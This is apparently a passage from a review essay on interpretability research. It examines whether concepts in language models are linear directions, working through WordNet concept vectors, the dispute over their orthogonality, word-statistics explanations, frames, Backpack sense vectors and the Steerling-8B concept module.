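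To test the vectors, the researchers fitted each one to 70% of a synset's words and projected the other 30% onto it. They divided each dot product by the vector's squared length, so the theory predicts 1 for words that have the concept and 0 for the rest. For most noun and verb synsets, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. The result for nouns in Llama 3 8B was similar. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the average for held-out words fell to about 0.

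This is good evidence that many WordNet categories correspond to directions in the unembedding matrix, because it covers hundreds of concepts and tests them on words that were not used in the fit. But the test may be easier than it looks, because Park and colleagues don't mention keeping the different forms of a word together when they split the lists. If *dog* was in the training set and *Dogs* in the held-out set, a high score for *Dogs* shows little about whether the vector generalises to other animals. Splitting by base word would avoid this problem.

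Random words are also an easy comparison because few of them are animals of any kind. The theory requires birds to score 0 on *mammal*, so testing words from neighbouring categories like this would show whether the vector represents mammals specifically or mostly animals in general.

Park and colleagues also report that the cosines between concepts and their refinements are close to zero, although *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes that this reflects the concepts' meaning.

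### What the logit shifts measure

To test whether a concept vector leaves narrower concepts unchanged, Park and colleagues calculated the effect of adding the difference between the vectors for two broad concepts to a hidden state. For *plant* and *animal*, they calculated how much the logit of the animal word rises relative to that of the plant word in every pair of such words. They did the same for pairs of mammal and reptile words, whose relative logits should not change. The table gives the average and standard deviation over all pairs.

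| Vector added | Shift between the broad concepts | Narrower concepts | Shift between the narrower concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *plant* to *animal* | 5.13 ± 1.17 | *mammal* to *reptile* | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| *fluid* to *solid* | 9.83 ± 1.11 | *crystal* to *food* | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| *scientist* to *contestant* | 14.42 ± 0.95 | *athlete* to *player* | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A shift of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. Between mammals and reptiles, the theory requires no change in the odds for any pair. The average shift is almost zero, but individual pairs vary with a standard deviation of 1.22, and a shift of that size changes the odds by a factor of 3.4.

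These shifts are calculated from dot products rather than measured in generated text. The shift between two tokens is v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), which doesn't depend on the hidden state, so calculating it requires only the unembedding matrix and the concept vectors.

The estimation method also makes the pattern likely. Park and colleagues fitted the vectors for this table to all the words in each list, including those whose shifts they report. Discriminant analysis favors a direction along which all animal words have similar projections, so it tends to give mammals and reptiles similar averages. Repeating the calculation on held-out words would be more informative, especially if it covered all the synsets instead of three examples.

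Adding a concept vector can change the probability of unrelated tokens, even if the vector is exact. Suppose the only possible next tokens are *father*, *friend* and *mother*, with logits 4, 2 and 0. The probability of *friend* is 12%. If we add a male-to-female vector that lowers the logit of *father* by 2 and raises that of *mother* by 2, all three logits equal 2 and the probability of *friend* rises to 33%. If we add the vector again, the logit of *father* falls to 0, that of *mother* rises to 4, and the probability of *friend* returns to 12%.

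Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, observed such a leak in Gemma 3 4B. When they steered the model from verbs like *maintain* towards third-person forms like *maintains*, the unrelated token *to* gained probability along the way. Instead of adding the concept vector to the hidden state, they add it to the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by each token's predicted probability. They then find the hidden state whose own average equals the result. They prove that, of all the hidden states that express the concept to the desired degree, this one changes the predicted probabilities least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution. They conclude that a flat geometry, in which one adds vectors to hidden states, is not enough to capture how a model represents meaning. Three of these researchers also wrote the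 papers on the causal inner product and WordNet.

### Other accounts of the same geometry

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) explain the geometry without assuming that the model needs to change one concept at a time. They first confirm that words tend to occur together more often the closer they are in WordNet. On average, the association falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words.

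From this, Nava and Wyart proved that when words form a regular tree, the first principal component of vectors built from their co-occurrence statistics, as in word2vec, depends only on a word's level in the tree. Later components separate large branches before smaller ones. In a small tree of organisms, the second component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors.

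The example with *dog* and *eagle* also fits this account, because (1, 1, 0) is common to all the animals and (1, −1, 0) separates mammals from birds. So the geometry could come from word statistics, whether or not the model uses *animal* as a separate concept. The two explanations are compatible, because a model trained to predict text has to learn which words occur together.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* objects that Park and colleagues define a concept only by the words that belong to it, not by the attributes those words share. It describes *bird* by attributes such as *can fly*, *has feathers* and *lays eggs*. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where a vector exceeds the thresholds for all of the concept's attributes. This allows degrees, since two birds can exceed a threshold by different amounts. But a penguin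 would fall outside *bird* if flying were one of the attributes.

These results about Gemma and Llama all concern static output vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes this limitation in the work of Park and colleagues and studies hierarchies across the layers. The whitening formula uses the vocabulary's unembedding vectors, so it has no obvious counterpart for representations within the layers.

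### Language families

In *When Language Representations Interact* (June 2026), Marinov, Sharma and colleagues applied the causal inner product to languages. They used single-token translation pairs to find a direction for each of the 28 pairings of eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance, in Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. Directions involving German also overlapped with capitalisation, presumably because German capitalises its nouns.

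The vectors for the four languages in each family formed a shape like a tetrahedron, roughly orthogonal to the family's direction. As with animals, the tetrahedron is weak evidence of the hierarchy that Marinov and colleagues infer, because almost any four vectors form one. The orthogonality and the overlaps between related languages are more informative. Adding a language direction to a hidden state shifted the logits as expected, but gave only limited control over the generated text.

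### Words made of several tokens

WordNet contains many words that a model has no single vector for. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, extend the linear representation hypothesis to such words. They start from a postulate about single tokens. If u(y) is the unembedding vector of token y and u₀ is the average over the vocabulary, then

u(y) − u₀ = Σ aᵢsᵢ,

where the sᵢ are the vectors of all the concepts the model knows. This is the same weighted sum as in other decompositions, with no reconstruction error. But they don't compute the coefficients aᵢ, and the equation can always be satisfied if the concept vectors span the space. It therefore says nothing about how any particular token decomposes. To estimate a concept, they average the vectors of tokens that share it.

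Valois and colleagues represent a word as a frame, an ordered sequence of linearly independent vectors, here the unembedding vectors of its tokens. A frame keeps the order of the tokens, which averaging their vectors would lose. For example, Gemma 2's tokenizer splits *admit* into *ad* and *mit*, and the Spanish *mitad* (half) into *mit* and *ad*, so the two words would have the same average. To compare two words, Valois and colleagues add up the whitened dot products of tokens in the same position and divide by the square root of the product of the two words' token counts. For *admit* and *mitad*, this compares *ad* with *mit* and *mit* with *ad*, so the words are not treated as identical. However, if a tokenizer splits *unhappy* into *un* and *happy*, comparing it with the single-token word *happy* pairs *happy* with *un* and ignores the token the two words share.

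A concept frame is the frame closest on average to the frames of all the words in a synset. Valois and colleagues built over 100,000 of them from the Open Multilingual WordNet, which links synsets across languages. A contrast such as *woman* minus *man* is the frame nearest to the difference between the two concept frames.

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Valois, Souza and colleagues report that 99.8% of words have linearly independent token vectors in the models they tested, so nearly all words qualify as frames. This is a weak test of the hypothesis because a few random vectors in a space of more than a thousand dimensions are almost certain to be independent, and any word that contains the same token twice automatically fails.

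They also found that words match the concept frames of their own synsets better than random frames do. But those same words determined the concept frames, and words can match a frame built from them even if they are unrelated. For example, four mutually orthogonal unit vectors each have a cosine of 0.5 with their average. Holding out some words from each synset, as Park and colleagues did, would be a better test. More useful evidence comes from synsets with words containing tokens such as *ism*, *ment* and *ship*, which occur in many unrelated words. In those synsets, words tended to match their concept better with frames than with averaged token vectors.

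Valois and colleagues demonstrated concept frames by using them to guide text generation. At each step, the program takes the model's k most probable next tokens and picks the one whose resulting hidden states best match a chosen frame. If the text so far is "I like" and the candidates are *beef*, *football* and *fruits*, the program should pick *fruits* when guided by the frame for *vegetarian*. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe women, its unguided answer mainly listed family roles. With *woman* minus *man* as the target, the answer emphasised biological traits. With *man* minus *woman*, it emphasised leadership and social position.

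They also measured how well the text matched the target as generation went on. In Llama 3.1 70B, unguided text drifted towards *man*, while choosing among three candidates kept the score for *woman* minus *man* near zero. Since the program always picks the candidate with the highest score, a rise in the score is expected whatever the frame represents. To test whether the text itself changed as intended, readers who don't know the target would have to judge it. Larger values of k make the guidance stronger but can make the text incoherent or repetitive.

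## Does the orthogonality of concept vectors show anything about the model?

The theory behind the WordNet vectors predicts that a concept's vector is orthogonal to the refinement leading from it to any narrower concept. Park and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2B by computing, for each noun synset and its parent in the hierarchy,

cos(v_child − v_parent, v_parent).

The values were close to zero throughout the hierarchy, and also for verbs and for nouns in Llama 3 8B. The cosines between refinements at successive levels were close to zero too.

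The dot product behind the cosine is v_child · v_parent − ‖v_parent‖², which is zero only if the projection of the child's vector onto the parent's equals the parent's vector. A value of zero therefore means that parent and child overlap heavily, not that they are unrelated. In the made-up example with v_animal = (1, 1, 0) and v_mammal = (2, 0, 0), the refinement is orthogonal to *animal*, but *mammal* and *animal* have a cosine of 0.71. The measured result implies a large overlap of this kind, and the dispute is about where it comes from.

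### The objection that the result is trivial

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues call the orthogonality "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran the original code on emotion words, grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and on five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated things each. Both sets produced plots much like those for animals, and the nonsense categories also formed simplices. The animal categories still formed simplices when a random, untrained matrix replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix.

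The number of dimensions partly explains the small cosines. Random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening explains the rest, because it pushes the cosines between token vectors towards this value whatever the model has learned. After whitening, the squared length of a token vector averages 2,048, and so does the squared dot product of two randomly chosen token vectors. A typical dot product is therefore about 45, which is 0.022 times the average squared length. Without whitening, vectors that varied mainly along 100 directions would have typical cosines of around 0.1.

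Golechha and colleagues illustrate the consequence with six tokens, *a* to *f*, whose whitened vectors are orthogonal. They invent a category, "blegg", that contains *a*, *b* and *c*, and a subcategory, "lant", that contains only *a*. They write the vector for "blegg" as a + b + c. If each token's vector has length 1, the "blegg" vector has a dot product of 1 with a and a squared length of 3. The test therefore gives 1 − 3 = −2, so the vectors are not orthogonal.

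The example works once the vectors have the lengths that the theory requires. The dot product of a concept's vector with each of the concept's members must equal the vector's squared length, which makes the vector for "blegg" the average, (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with a and its squared length are both 1/3, so their difference is zero. Any invented hierarchy passes the test if the tokens are orthogonal. Gemma's 256,000 tokens can't all be orthogonal in 2,048 dimensions, but if most pairs nearly are, an invented hierarchy should nearly pass.

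The emotion plots are less damaging than they look. Golechha and colleagues expected joy words to score below zero on the sadness vector because joy and sadness are opposites, but they scored around zero. The theory requires a score of zero for every word outside a concept. The sadness vector separates sad words from the whole vocabulary, most of which is neither sad nor joyful, so its negative direction doesn't represent joy. The vector from sadness to joy is the difference between the two concept vectors.

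The plots also leave out the joy vector itself. When Park's team estimated it from the same word lists, it had a cosine of 0.22 with the sadness vector, and the sadness vector had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference between the joy and sadness vectors. So the procedure does not make every pair of vectors orthogonal.

Nonsense categories look convincing in a plot because, in 2,048 dimensions, some direction almost always gives a hundred words the same score. That direction carries no information about other words, which is why Park and colleagues' shuffled vectors failed on held-out words.

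### Random parents

Near-orthogonality in high dimensions can't by itself explain a cosine of zero in this test. If child and parent are orthogonal and equally long, subtracting the parent leaves a vector that points partly away from it, and the result is −0.71. As Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, points out, two equally long vectors with cosine ρ give

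−√((1 − ρ)/2).

Park and colleagues included such a comparison, replacing each synset's parent with a randomly chosen synset, and the cosines moved far from zero. They conclude that the orthogonality isn't simply a by-product of high dimensions. Lee and colleagues answer that the contrast is itself trivial. A random parent has almost no dot product with the child, so its dot product with the difference between child and parent is close to minus the parent's squared length, which is never zero for a nonzero vector.

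I think both are right about different things. The control rules out the simplest version of the objection, because unrelated directions give about −0.7 and the real hierarchy gives about 0. But it only shows that a child overlaps with its true parent more than with a random one. The word lists guarantee this, since every word listed under *mammal* is also listed under *animal*.

### Shuffled tokens and nested lists

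To separate the effect of meaning from the effect of nesting, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens and estimated the concept vectors again. The list of tokens under *mammal* is still contained in the list under *animal*, but the tokens now have the vectors of arbitrary words. The cosines stayed close to zero. Park and colleagues explain this with the same arithmetic as in the six-token example, so they agree with their critics on this point.

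They then broke the nesting by independently sampling 70% of each synset's words, so a word could be in the sample for *mammal* but not the one for *animal*.

| Vectors | Full, nested lists | Independent 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Real tokens, true parent | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Shuffled tokens, true parent | close to 0 | about −0.2 |
| Real tokens, random parent | far below 0 | far below 0 |

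A value of −0.2 is about nine times the typical cosine of random directions, and sampling the word lists explains its size. Suppose a parent has 100 words and its child has 50 of them, all with orthogonal vectors of length 1, and each concept vector is an average. With the full lists, the parent's squared length and its dot product with the child are both 0.01, so the parent is orthogonal to the difference between child and parent. With separate 70% samples, the dot product is still about 0.01, but the parent's squared length rises to 0.014 because it averages only 70 words. The cosine between the parent and the difference is then −0.24. If the parent has three times as many words as the child, it is −0.19.

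This effect is weaker for real tokens if the words in a category resemble one another. For example, if every pair of the 100 words had a cosine of 0.1, the same sampling would give −0.08 instead of −0.24, because the part they share doesn't depend on which words are in the sample. The control therefore shows that random vectors would not do equally well. It also shows that words in a WordNet category share a direction, as the test on held-out words had already shown.

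It is much weaker evidence that each refinement is orthogonal to its parent. If concept vectors are averages and a parent's words divide completely among its children, the dot products of the refinements with the parent must average to zero, weighted by the number of words, whatever the vectors are. Suppose two equally large children have averages (3, 1) and (1, −1). Their parent is (2, 0), and the refinements are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their dot products with the parent are 2 and −2, which average to zero even though neither refinement is orthogonal to the parent.

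The estimator also helps explain why the cosines are small for individual child concepts, because it tends to even out differences between mammals and birds on the *animal* vector. A stricter test would fit the *animal* vector without any mammals and then check whether mammals score as high on it as other animals do.

Sibling concepts such as *mammal* and *bird* give better evidence, because they have few words in common, so nesting can't make their vectors overlap. In the real matrix, concepts closer together in WordNet tended to have vectors with higher cosine similarity, so siblings tended to be similar. Park and colleagues found that after shuffling, only concepts with nested word lists were still similar, and siblings were nearly orthogonal. The similarity between siblings is therefore evidence about the trained model, because random vectors would not produce it.

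When Park and colleagues centred the token vectors but did not whiten them, the parent and refinement were no longer close to orthogonal. This would be expected if the causal inner product is the right one for meaning, but also if whitening produces the near-orthogonality.

### Concepts without nested lists

Gangloff applied the same estimator to mathematical concepts, whose hierarchy follows from their definitions. For instance, every group is a monoid because a group satisfies all the conditions for a monoid and one more. Gangloff had a language model write up to 90 short texts about each concept, then took the vectors from other models' hidden states as they processed those texts. The cosines were between −0.67 and −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones. By the formula above, the cosine between a true parent and its child was only about 0.1.

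Each concept had its own texts, so the texts about groups didn't count as texts about monoids. The orthogonality disappeared, which supports the view that nested lists cause much of the orthogonality in WordNet. But the experiment also differs from the WordNet one in using hidden states and concepts whose names often take several tokens. Adding the texts about groups to those about monoids would show how much of the difference comes from nesting.

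Gangloff's vectors still reflected how close two concepts are in the hierarchy, but not which of them includes the other. Simple word statistics from the texts captured closeness at least as well, and after Gangloff removed what these statistics explained, the concept vectors no longer reflected closeness. However, a classifier trained on the hidden states could detect whether a particular object was an instance of a structure, and it failed when given word statistics instead. So the models represent the direction of the hierarchy in some form that these vectors don't capture.

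### A geometry that follows from word counts

Nava and Wyart base their account of the WordNet geometry on word statistics too. For two words i and j, let P_ij be the probability that they occur near each other and P_i and P_j their individual probabilities. Their measure of association is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)).

M_ij is zero if words i and j occur together as often as chance predicts, and it always lies between −2 and 2. In embeddings like those of word2vec, the dot product of the two words' vectors is close to M_ij.

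Nava and Wyart computed the table from the English Wikipedia, using words that are single tokens in Gemma and leaving out ambiguous ones. For words d steps apart in WordNet, the average association was close to

f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d).

The association is 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for two siblings and 0.05 for a pair three steps apart, so it falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each step.

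The two theorems concern an idealised tree in which every word above the bottom level has two children and the association between two words depends only on their distance in the tree. The first theorem is that the principal components come in two kinds. Some assign the same value to all words on a level. The others contrast the two branches below a single word and are zero everywhere else. This follows from the tree's symmetry, since swapping the two branches below any word leaves all distances unchanged.

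The second theorem proves the order described earlier, from large branches to small ones, for the leading contrast at each branching point. It assumes that the association is positive and falls with distance.

The smallest case has one parent and two children. With the fitted values, the strongest component (eigenvalue 2.86) has the same sign for all three words. The second (1.80) contrasts the two children with each other, and the third (1.24) contrasts the parent with both children.

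To test the theory on real vectors, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root words such as *organism* and *cognition*. They measured the overlap between the space spanned by the k strongest components the theory predicts and the space spanned by the k strongest in the actual vectors. The score is 1 for a perfect match and averages k/15 for random directions. Both the word2vec-style vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors scored well above their shuffled versions. The result also held against a stricter control that kept each tree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions within the tree. With seven-word trees, which were available for 144 roots, most roots still scored above that control.

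The match also held for Gemma's vectors without whitening, so whitening can't be its cause. The match was much weaker in hidden states from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B.

Finally, Nava and Wyart ran the original orthogonality test on artificial vectors built only from the formula for f(d), drawing the 70% samples independently as Park and colleagues had. True parents again gave cosines near but not exactly zero, while random parents gave cosines far from zero. The artificial vectors were never part of a language model, so passing this test is not evidence that a model uses *animal* as a separate, adjustable concept.

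The argument still has a gap, because the artificial vectors are computed from WordNet distances with a smooth formula, which builds the hierarchy in from the start. Real word counts scatter widely around that formula. Running the orthogonality test on vectors made from the actual counts would show whether the pattern still appears. Nava and Wyart also conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model but doesn't arise because it is useful. Their results show only the weaker claim that usefulness isn't needed to explain the pattern.

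### Circles from the same statistics

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that shares several authors with this one, studies concepts that form a continuous scale. It found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. If a table of co-occurrences depends only on that time, moving every month forward by one leaves it unchanged, just as swapping two branches leaves the distances in a tree unchanged. The table's principal components must then be waves, and the two strongest go through one cycle a year. Plotting these two against each other places the twelve months on a circle.

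Neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart on this circle, so January and April are at right angles and January and July point in opposite directions. The right angle between January and April reflects their three-month gap and doesn't show that the concepts are independent. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle in word embeddings and in the hidden states of language models, along with curved lines for historical years and rough maps for American states.

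They also tested how much the circle depends on months occurring together. After they deleted every month–month entry from a table of 25,000 words, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order (they left out *May*, which is ambiguous). Other seasonal words, such as *ski* and *beach*, carry the same information. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen* were not. A similar deletion for *animal* and its descendants would be a good test of whether the WordNet geometry depends on the words in the hierarchy or on the rest of the vocabulary.

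### Why training might favor right angles

Word counts explain which vectors end up similar. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) asks why a model that predicts the next token represents unrelated concepts as orthogonal directions. In the paper's simplified model, each token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context determines some of them and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not whether it is *king* or *queen*.

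The log-odds of *queen* over *king* are λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), where λ is the final hidden state and γ gives the output vectors. Suppose that a change in the context settles something unrelated to sex, and the hidden state becomes λ′. If the model has learned the right probabilities, the odds don't change, so

(λ′ − λ) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = 0.

So the hidden-state direction for one concept is orthogonal to the output direction for the other. If each concept's hidden-state direction is also the same as its output direction, the two output directions are orthogonal.

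Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent causes this match. When a context rules out a concept, training pushes the probability of some tokens towards zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the relevant dot products keep growing. For a simplified part of the training problem, they prove that this growth aligns all the differences for one concept with each other and with the concept's direction in the hidden states.

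Their argument uses the ordinary dot product, with no whitening. In their main simulations, the vectors had only as many dimensions as there were concepts (three to seven), far too few for random directions to be nearly orthogonal. In the output vectors, differences for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more.

In the simulations, the vectors for different concepts became nearly orthogonal given enough dimensions, even when the concepts were correlated in the data, so orthogonality did not show which concepts were independent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the vectors grow so long that a moderate dot product between two of them gives a small cosine. In real vocabularies, related concepts don't always become nearly orthogonal. Kozlowski and colleagues found overlaps between scales such as *kind*–*cruel*, and these overlaps followed human ratings.

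Jiang and colleagues studied 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, each defined by word pairs. Pairs for the same concept pointed in similar directions, and the directions for different concepts were almost orthogonal. Only the similarity within a concept is good evidence for the theory, because random directions in a model of that size would also be almost orthogonal.

In image models, training made the directions for different properties more orthogonal, though not completely so. This is the opposite of what the triviality objection would suggest. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) measures how an image's vector changes when one property of the image changes. Changes in different properties had an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models, compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialised one. An untrained image network still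 processes its input, so its vectors are not random in the way that an untrained unembedding matrix is.

### Orthogonal but related

Two sets of concepts can be closely related even when their directions are almost orthogonal. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared words for states of water with temperatures in degrees, using vectors from the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. They subtracted one concept vector from another to get steps within each set, then matched steps across the sets, such as *icy water* to *boiling water* with 1 °C to 100 °C. Matching steps had an average cosine of 0.07, so the two sets did not share a strong direction for "warmer".

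They then tested whether steps that point in similar directions among the water words match steps that do so among the temperatures. Across 49 steps, the rank correlation between the two patterns of similarity was 0.62. With shuffled labels it averaged 0.31, which is above zero because steps that share a starting point or an end point are similar whatever the labels. The two sets are thus arranged alike in nearly separate parts of the space. A decomposition that looks for a shared *temperature* atom could miss this relation, and the two sets would look almost unrelated in a table of the cosines between them.

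## Can a language model be trained so that its vectors decompose by construction?

Every method covered so far starts from a trained model. Even Concept Layers adds a layer to an existing model and retrains the layers above it. The alternative is to fix the form of the decomposition before training, so the model has to compute its output from the terms of a sum. The decomposition is then exact, but researchers still have to find out what each term means.

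*Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (Şenel, Koç and colleagues, 2018) applies an early version of the idea to plain word embeddings. It argues that transforming finished embeddings distorts their structure, and that making embeddings interpretable usually lowers their accuracy on word similarity and analogy tests. (Rotations are an exception.) Its training objective instead ties chosen dimensions to concepts and rewards high values on a concept's dimension for the words listed under that concept. Because of this reward, only unlisted words can show whether the dimension represents the concept more generally.

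### Several fixed vectors per token

The design closest to token embeddings is the Backpack, which Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Backpack Language Models*. It gives each token several static vectors, called sense vectors. If C(x)_ℓ is sense ℓ of token x, the model's output state at position i is

o_i = Σ α_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ, summed over all senses ℓ and all tokens x_j so far.

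An ordinary transformer computes the weights α from the text. They are never negative, and for each sense they add up to 1 over the tokens. Because o_i is a weighted sum of sense vectors, each sense vector adds its weight times its dot product with a token's unembedding vector to that token's logit.

Suppose one sense of *nurse* has a dot product of 3 with *she* and 1 with *he*. At a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the logit of *she* and 0.5 to the logit of *he*, which multiplies the odds of *she* over *he* by 2.7. At a weight of 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.2. Because the context changes only the size of the effect, an edit to a sense vector shifts the logits in the same direction in every text.

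A lookup table with 16 sense vectors for each of 50,257 tokens would need over 600 million parameters at GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. Hewitt and colleagues' Backpack model avoids this by using a shared network to compute the 16 sense vectors from each token embedding. The model's output state, rather than the token embedding, is a sum of sense vectors, each of which belongs to a token and does not change with context.

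### What the design costs

The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters, of which 124 million belong to the transformer that computes the weights. Hewitt and colleagues compared it with a 124-million-parameter transformer trained on the same web text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Test | Backpack, 170M | Transformer, 124M |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text | 20.1 | 20.2 |
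| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 37.5% | 34.9% |
| Preferring grammatical sentences (BLiMP) | 76.3% | 81.9% |

The Backpack matches or beats the transformer except on grammar, but it has 37% more parameters and takes longer to train. A transformer with 170 million parameters would be a fairer comparison, and would probably predict text better than the smaller one.

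This design needs more than one vector per token. In a smaller Backpack trained for less time, perplexity fell from 38.6 with one sense vector per token to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64.

### What the senses encode

Hewitt and colleagues interpreted a sense vector by listing the words whose logits it raises most. Sense vectors with the same number tended to play the same role for many words, perhaps because one network produces all the senses.

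| Sense | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Next piece of text | *interest*: *rate*, *rates*, *groups* |
| 7 | Associations of names | *Messi*: *Argentina*, *Barcelona* |
| 12 | Related words | *tasty*: *culinary*, *delicious* |
| 14 | Objects of verbs | *build*: *bridges*, *wall*, *rapport* |

Each sense represents a way the word helps to predict other words, rather than a dictionary meaning. For *science*, different senses make *fiction*, *replication* and *settled* more likely, all of which may follow the word or occur near it.

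The role names come from short lists of top words, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that a sense also affects the rest of the vocabulary. Human similarity ratings give some independent support for the roles. On a test of verb similarity, cosines between sense 14 vectors had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the ratings, compared with 0.37 for the token embeddings of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Sense 12 did better than GPT-J on three of the four tests. However, these senses were chosen from the 16 vectors a Backpack has for each word, while GPT-J has only one.

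### Editing a sense

Sense 10 of many profession words, such as *nurse* and *CEO*, favors the stereotypical pronoun. To measure this bias, Hewitt and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "My CEO said that" and divided the probability of the more likely pronoun, *he* or *she*, by the probability of the other. An unbiased model would have an average ratio of 1.

| Model | Unedited | Direction or sense removed | Best fraction removed for each profession |
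|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack (sense 10) | 4.34 | 2.88 | 2.16 |
| Transformer (*he* − *she* in the token embedding) | 7.02 | 6.72 | 7.02 |

Editing a token embedding may have little effect on a transformer's output. Removing the obvious gender direction from a profession's embedding hardly changed the pronouns, possibly because the layers above can infer the stereotype from the rest of the vector. In a Backpack, a sense vector is only scaled by a weight before it contributes to the logits. Even so, the ratio stayed well above 1, so sense 10 does not contain all of the bias. The prompts were also simple, with one profession word each.

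A second edit changed the company associated with *MacBook* from Apple to HP. In each sense vector of *MacBook*, it replaced the component along the embedding of *Apple* with a matching amount of *HP*. For example, if *Apple* is (1, 0), *HP* is (0, 1) and the sense vector is (3, 1), the edited vector is (0, 4), so its dot product with *Apple* falls from 3 to 0 and its dot product with *HP* rises from 1 to 4. In sample texts, the edited model mentioned the MacBook and then wrote about HP's computers. Hewitt and colleagues present a few samples as a proof of concept and do not report how often the edit works.

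Hewitt et al. do not consider Backpacks inherently interpretable, and believe no architecture is. The transformer that chooses the weights on the sense vectors is as opaque as any other. They also note that once a text supplies as many independent sense vectors as there are dimensions, a sufficiently complex network could use them as an arbitrary basis. With 16 senses per token, 48 tokens supply 768 vectors. The restrictions on the weights make this harder, but in principle the network could combine senses into an output unrelated to what any of them seems to mean.

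Hewitt and colleagues left open whether the design suits languages whose tokens match words less closely, and whether it works in larger models. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied the same architecture to Chinese characters. The largest later model with a similar aim uses named concepts instead of senses.

### A vocabulary of concepts

That model is Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues built at the company Guide Labs. It has 8 billion parameters, and it decomposes hidden states, not token embeddings. A concept module between the last layer and the unembedding matrix splits each hidden state h into three parts:

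h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

The Kᵢ are the vectors of 33,732 known concepts, which have labels. The Uⱼ are the vectors of 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns during training, and ε is the residual. Small networks take h as input and compute the coefficients kᵢ and uⱼ, which lie between 0 and 1. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at each position.

The model stores the known concept vectors much as it stores token embeddings, in a table with one static row per concept. Each known concept adds kᵢKᵢ · W_y to the logit of token y, where W_y is y's unembedding vector. Steerling uses the same matrix at the input and output, so W_y is also y's token embedding. The dot product Kᵢ · W_y therefore relates a named concept to a token embedding, but the model never decomposes the embedding itself into a sum of concepts.

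Madsen and colleagues made the concept list in three steps:

1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and a language model tagged each chunk with topics, tone and purpose. This produced 14 million distinct tags.
2. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.
3. They trained a classifier to assign concepts to new text and ran it on 11 billion chunks.

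To check the names, they showed human annotators only the words that were unusually common in a concept's chunks. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and judged the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second test of 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted such word lists. The machine-made names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. Both tests compared the names with the training text, not with the vectors the model later learned.

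The training labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which token, so the model only has to detect it at one or more positions. Training also replaces some predicted coefficients with the labelled ones, which discourages the model from using a coefficient to carry unrelated information. Training randomly drops the residual so that the model relies on it less, and penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts.

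### Benchmark scores and the concepts' share

After training on 1.35 trillion tokens, Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks. Older open models of similar size ranged from 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B, and used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These scores do not isolate the concept module's effect on performance, because Steerling is also a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens within a block instead of always writing from left to right.

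Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the module. They conclude that the module adds a small offset to the loss that does not grow with scale. But in their fitted curves, loss falls faster with scale in the models that have the module. They attribute this to the fixed size of the concept list, which hurts the smallest models most. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling. Measuring its effect on loss directly at Steerling's size would require an 8-billion-parameter model without the module.

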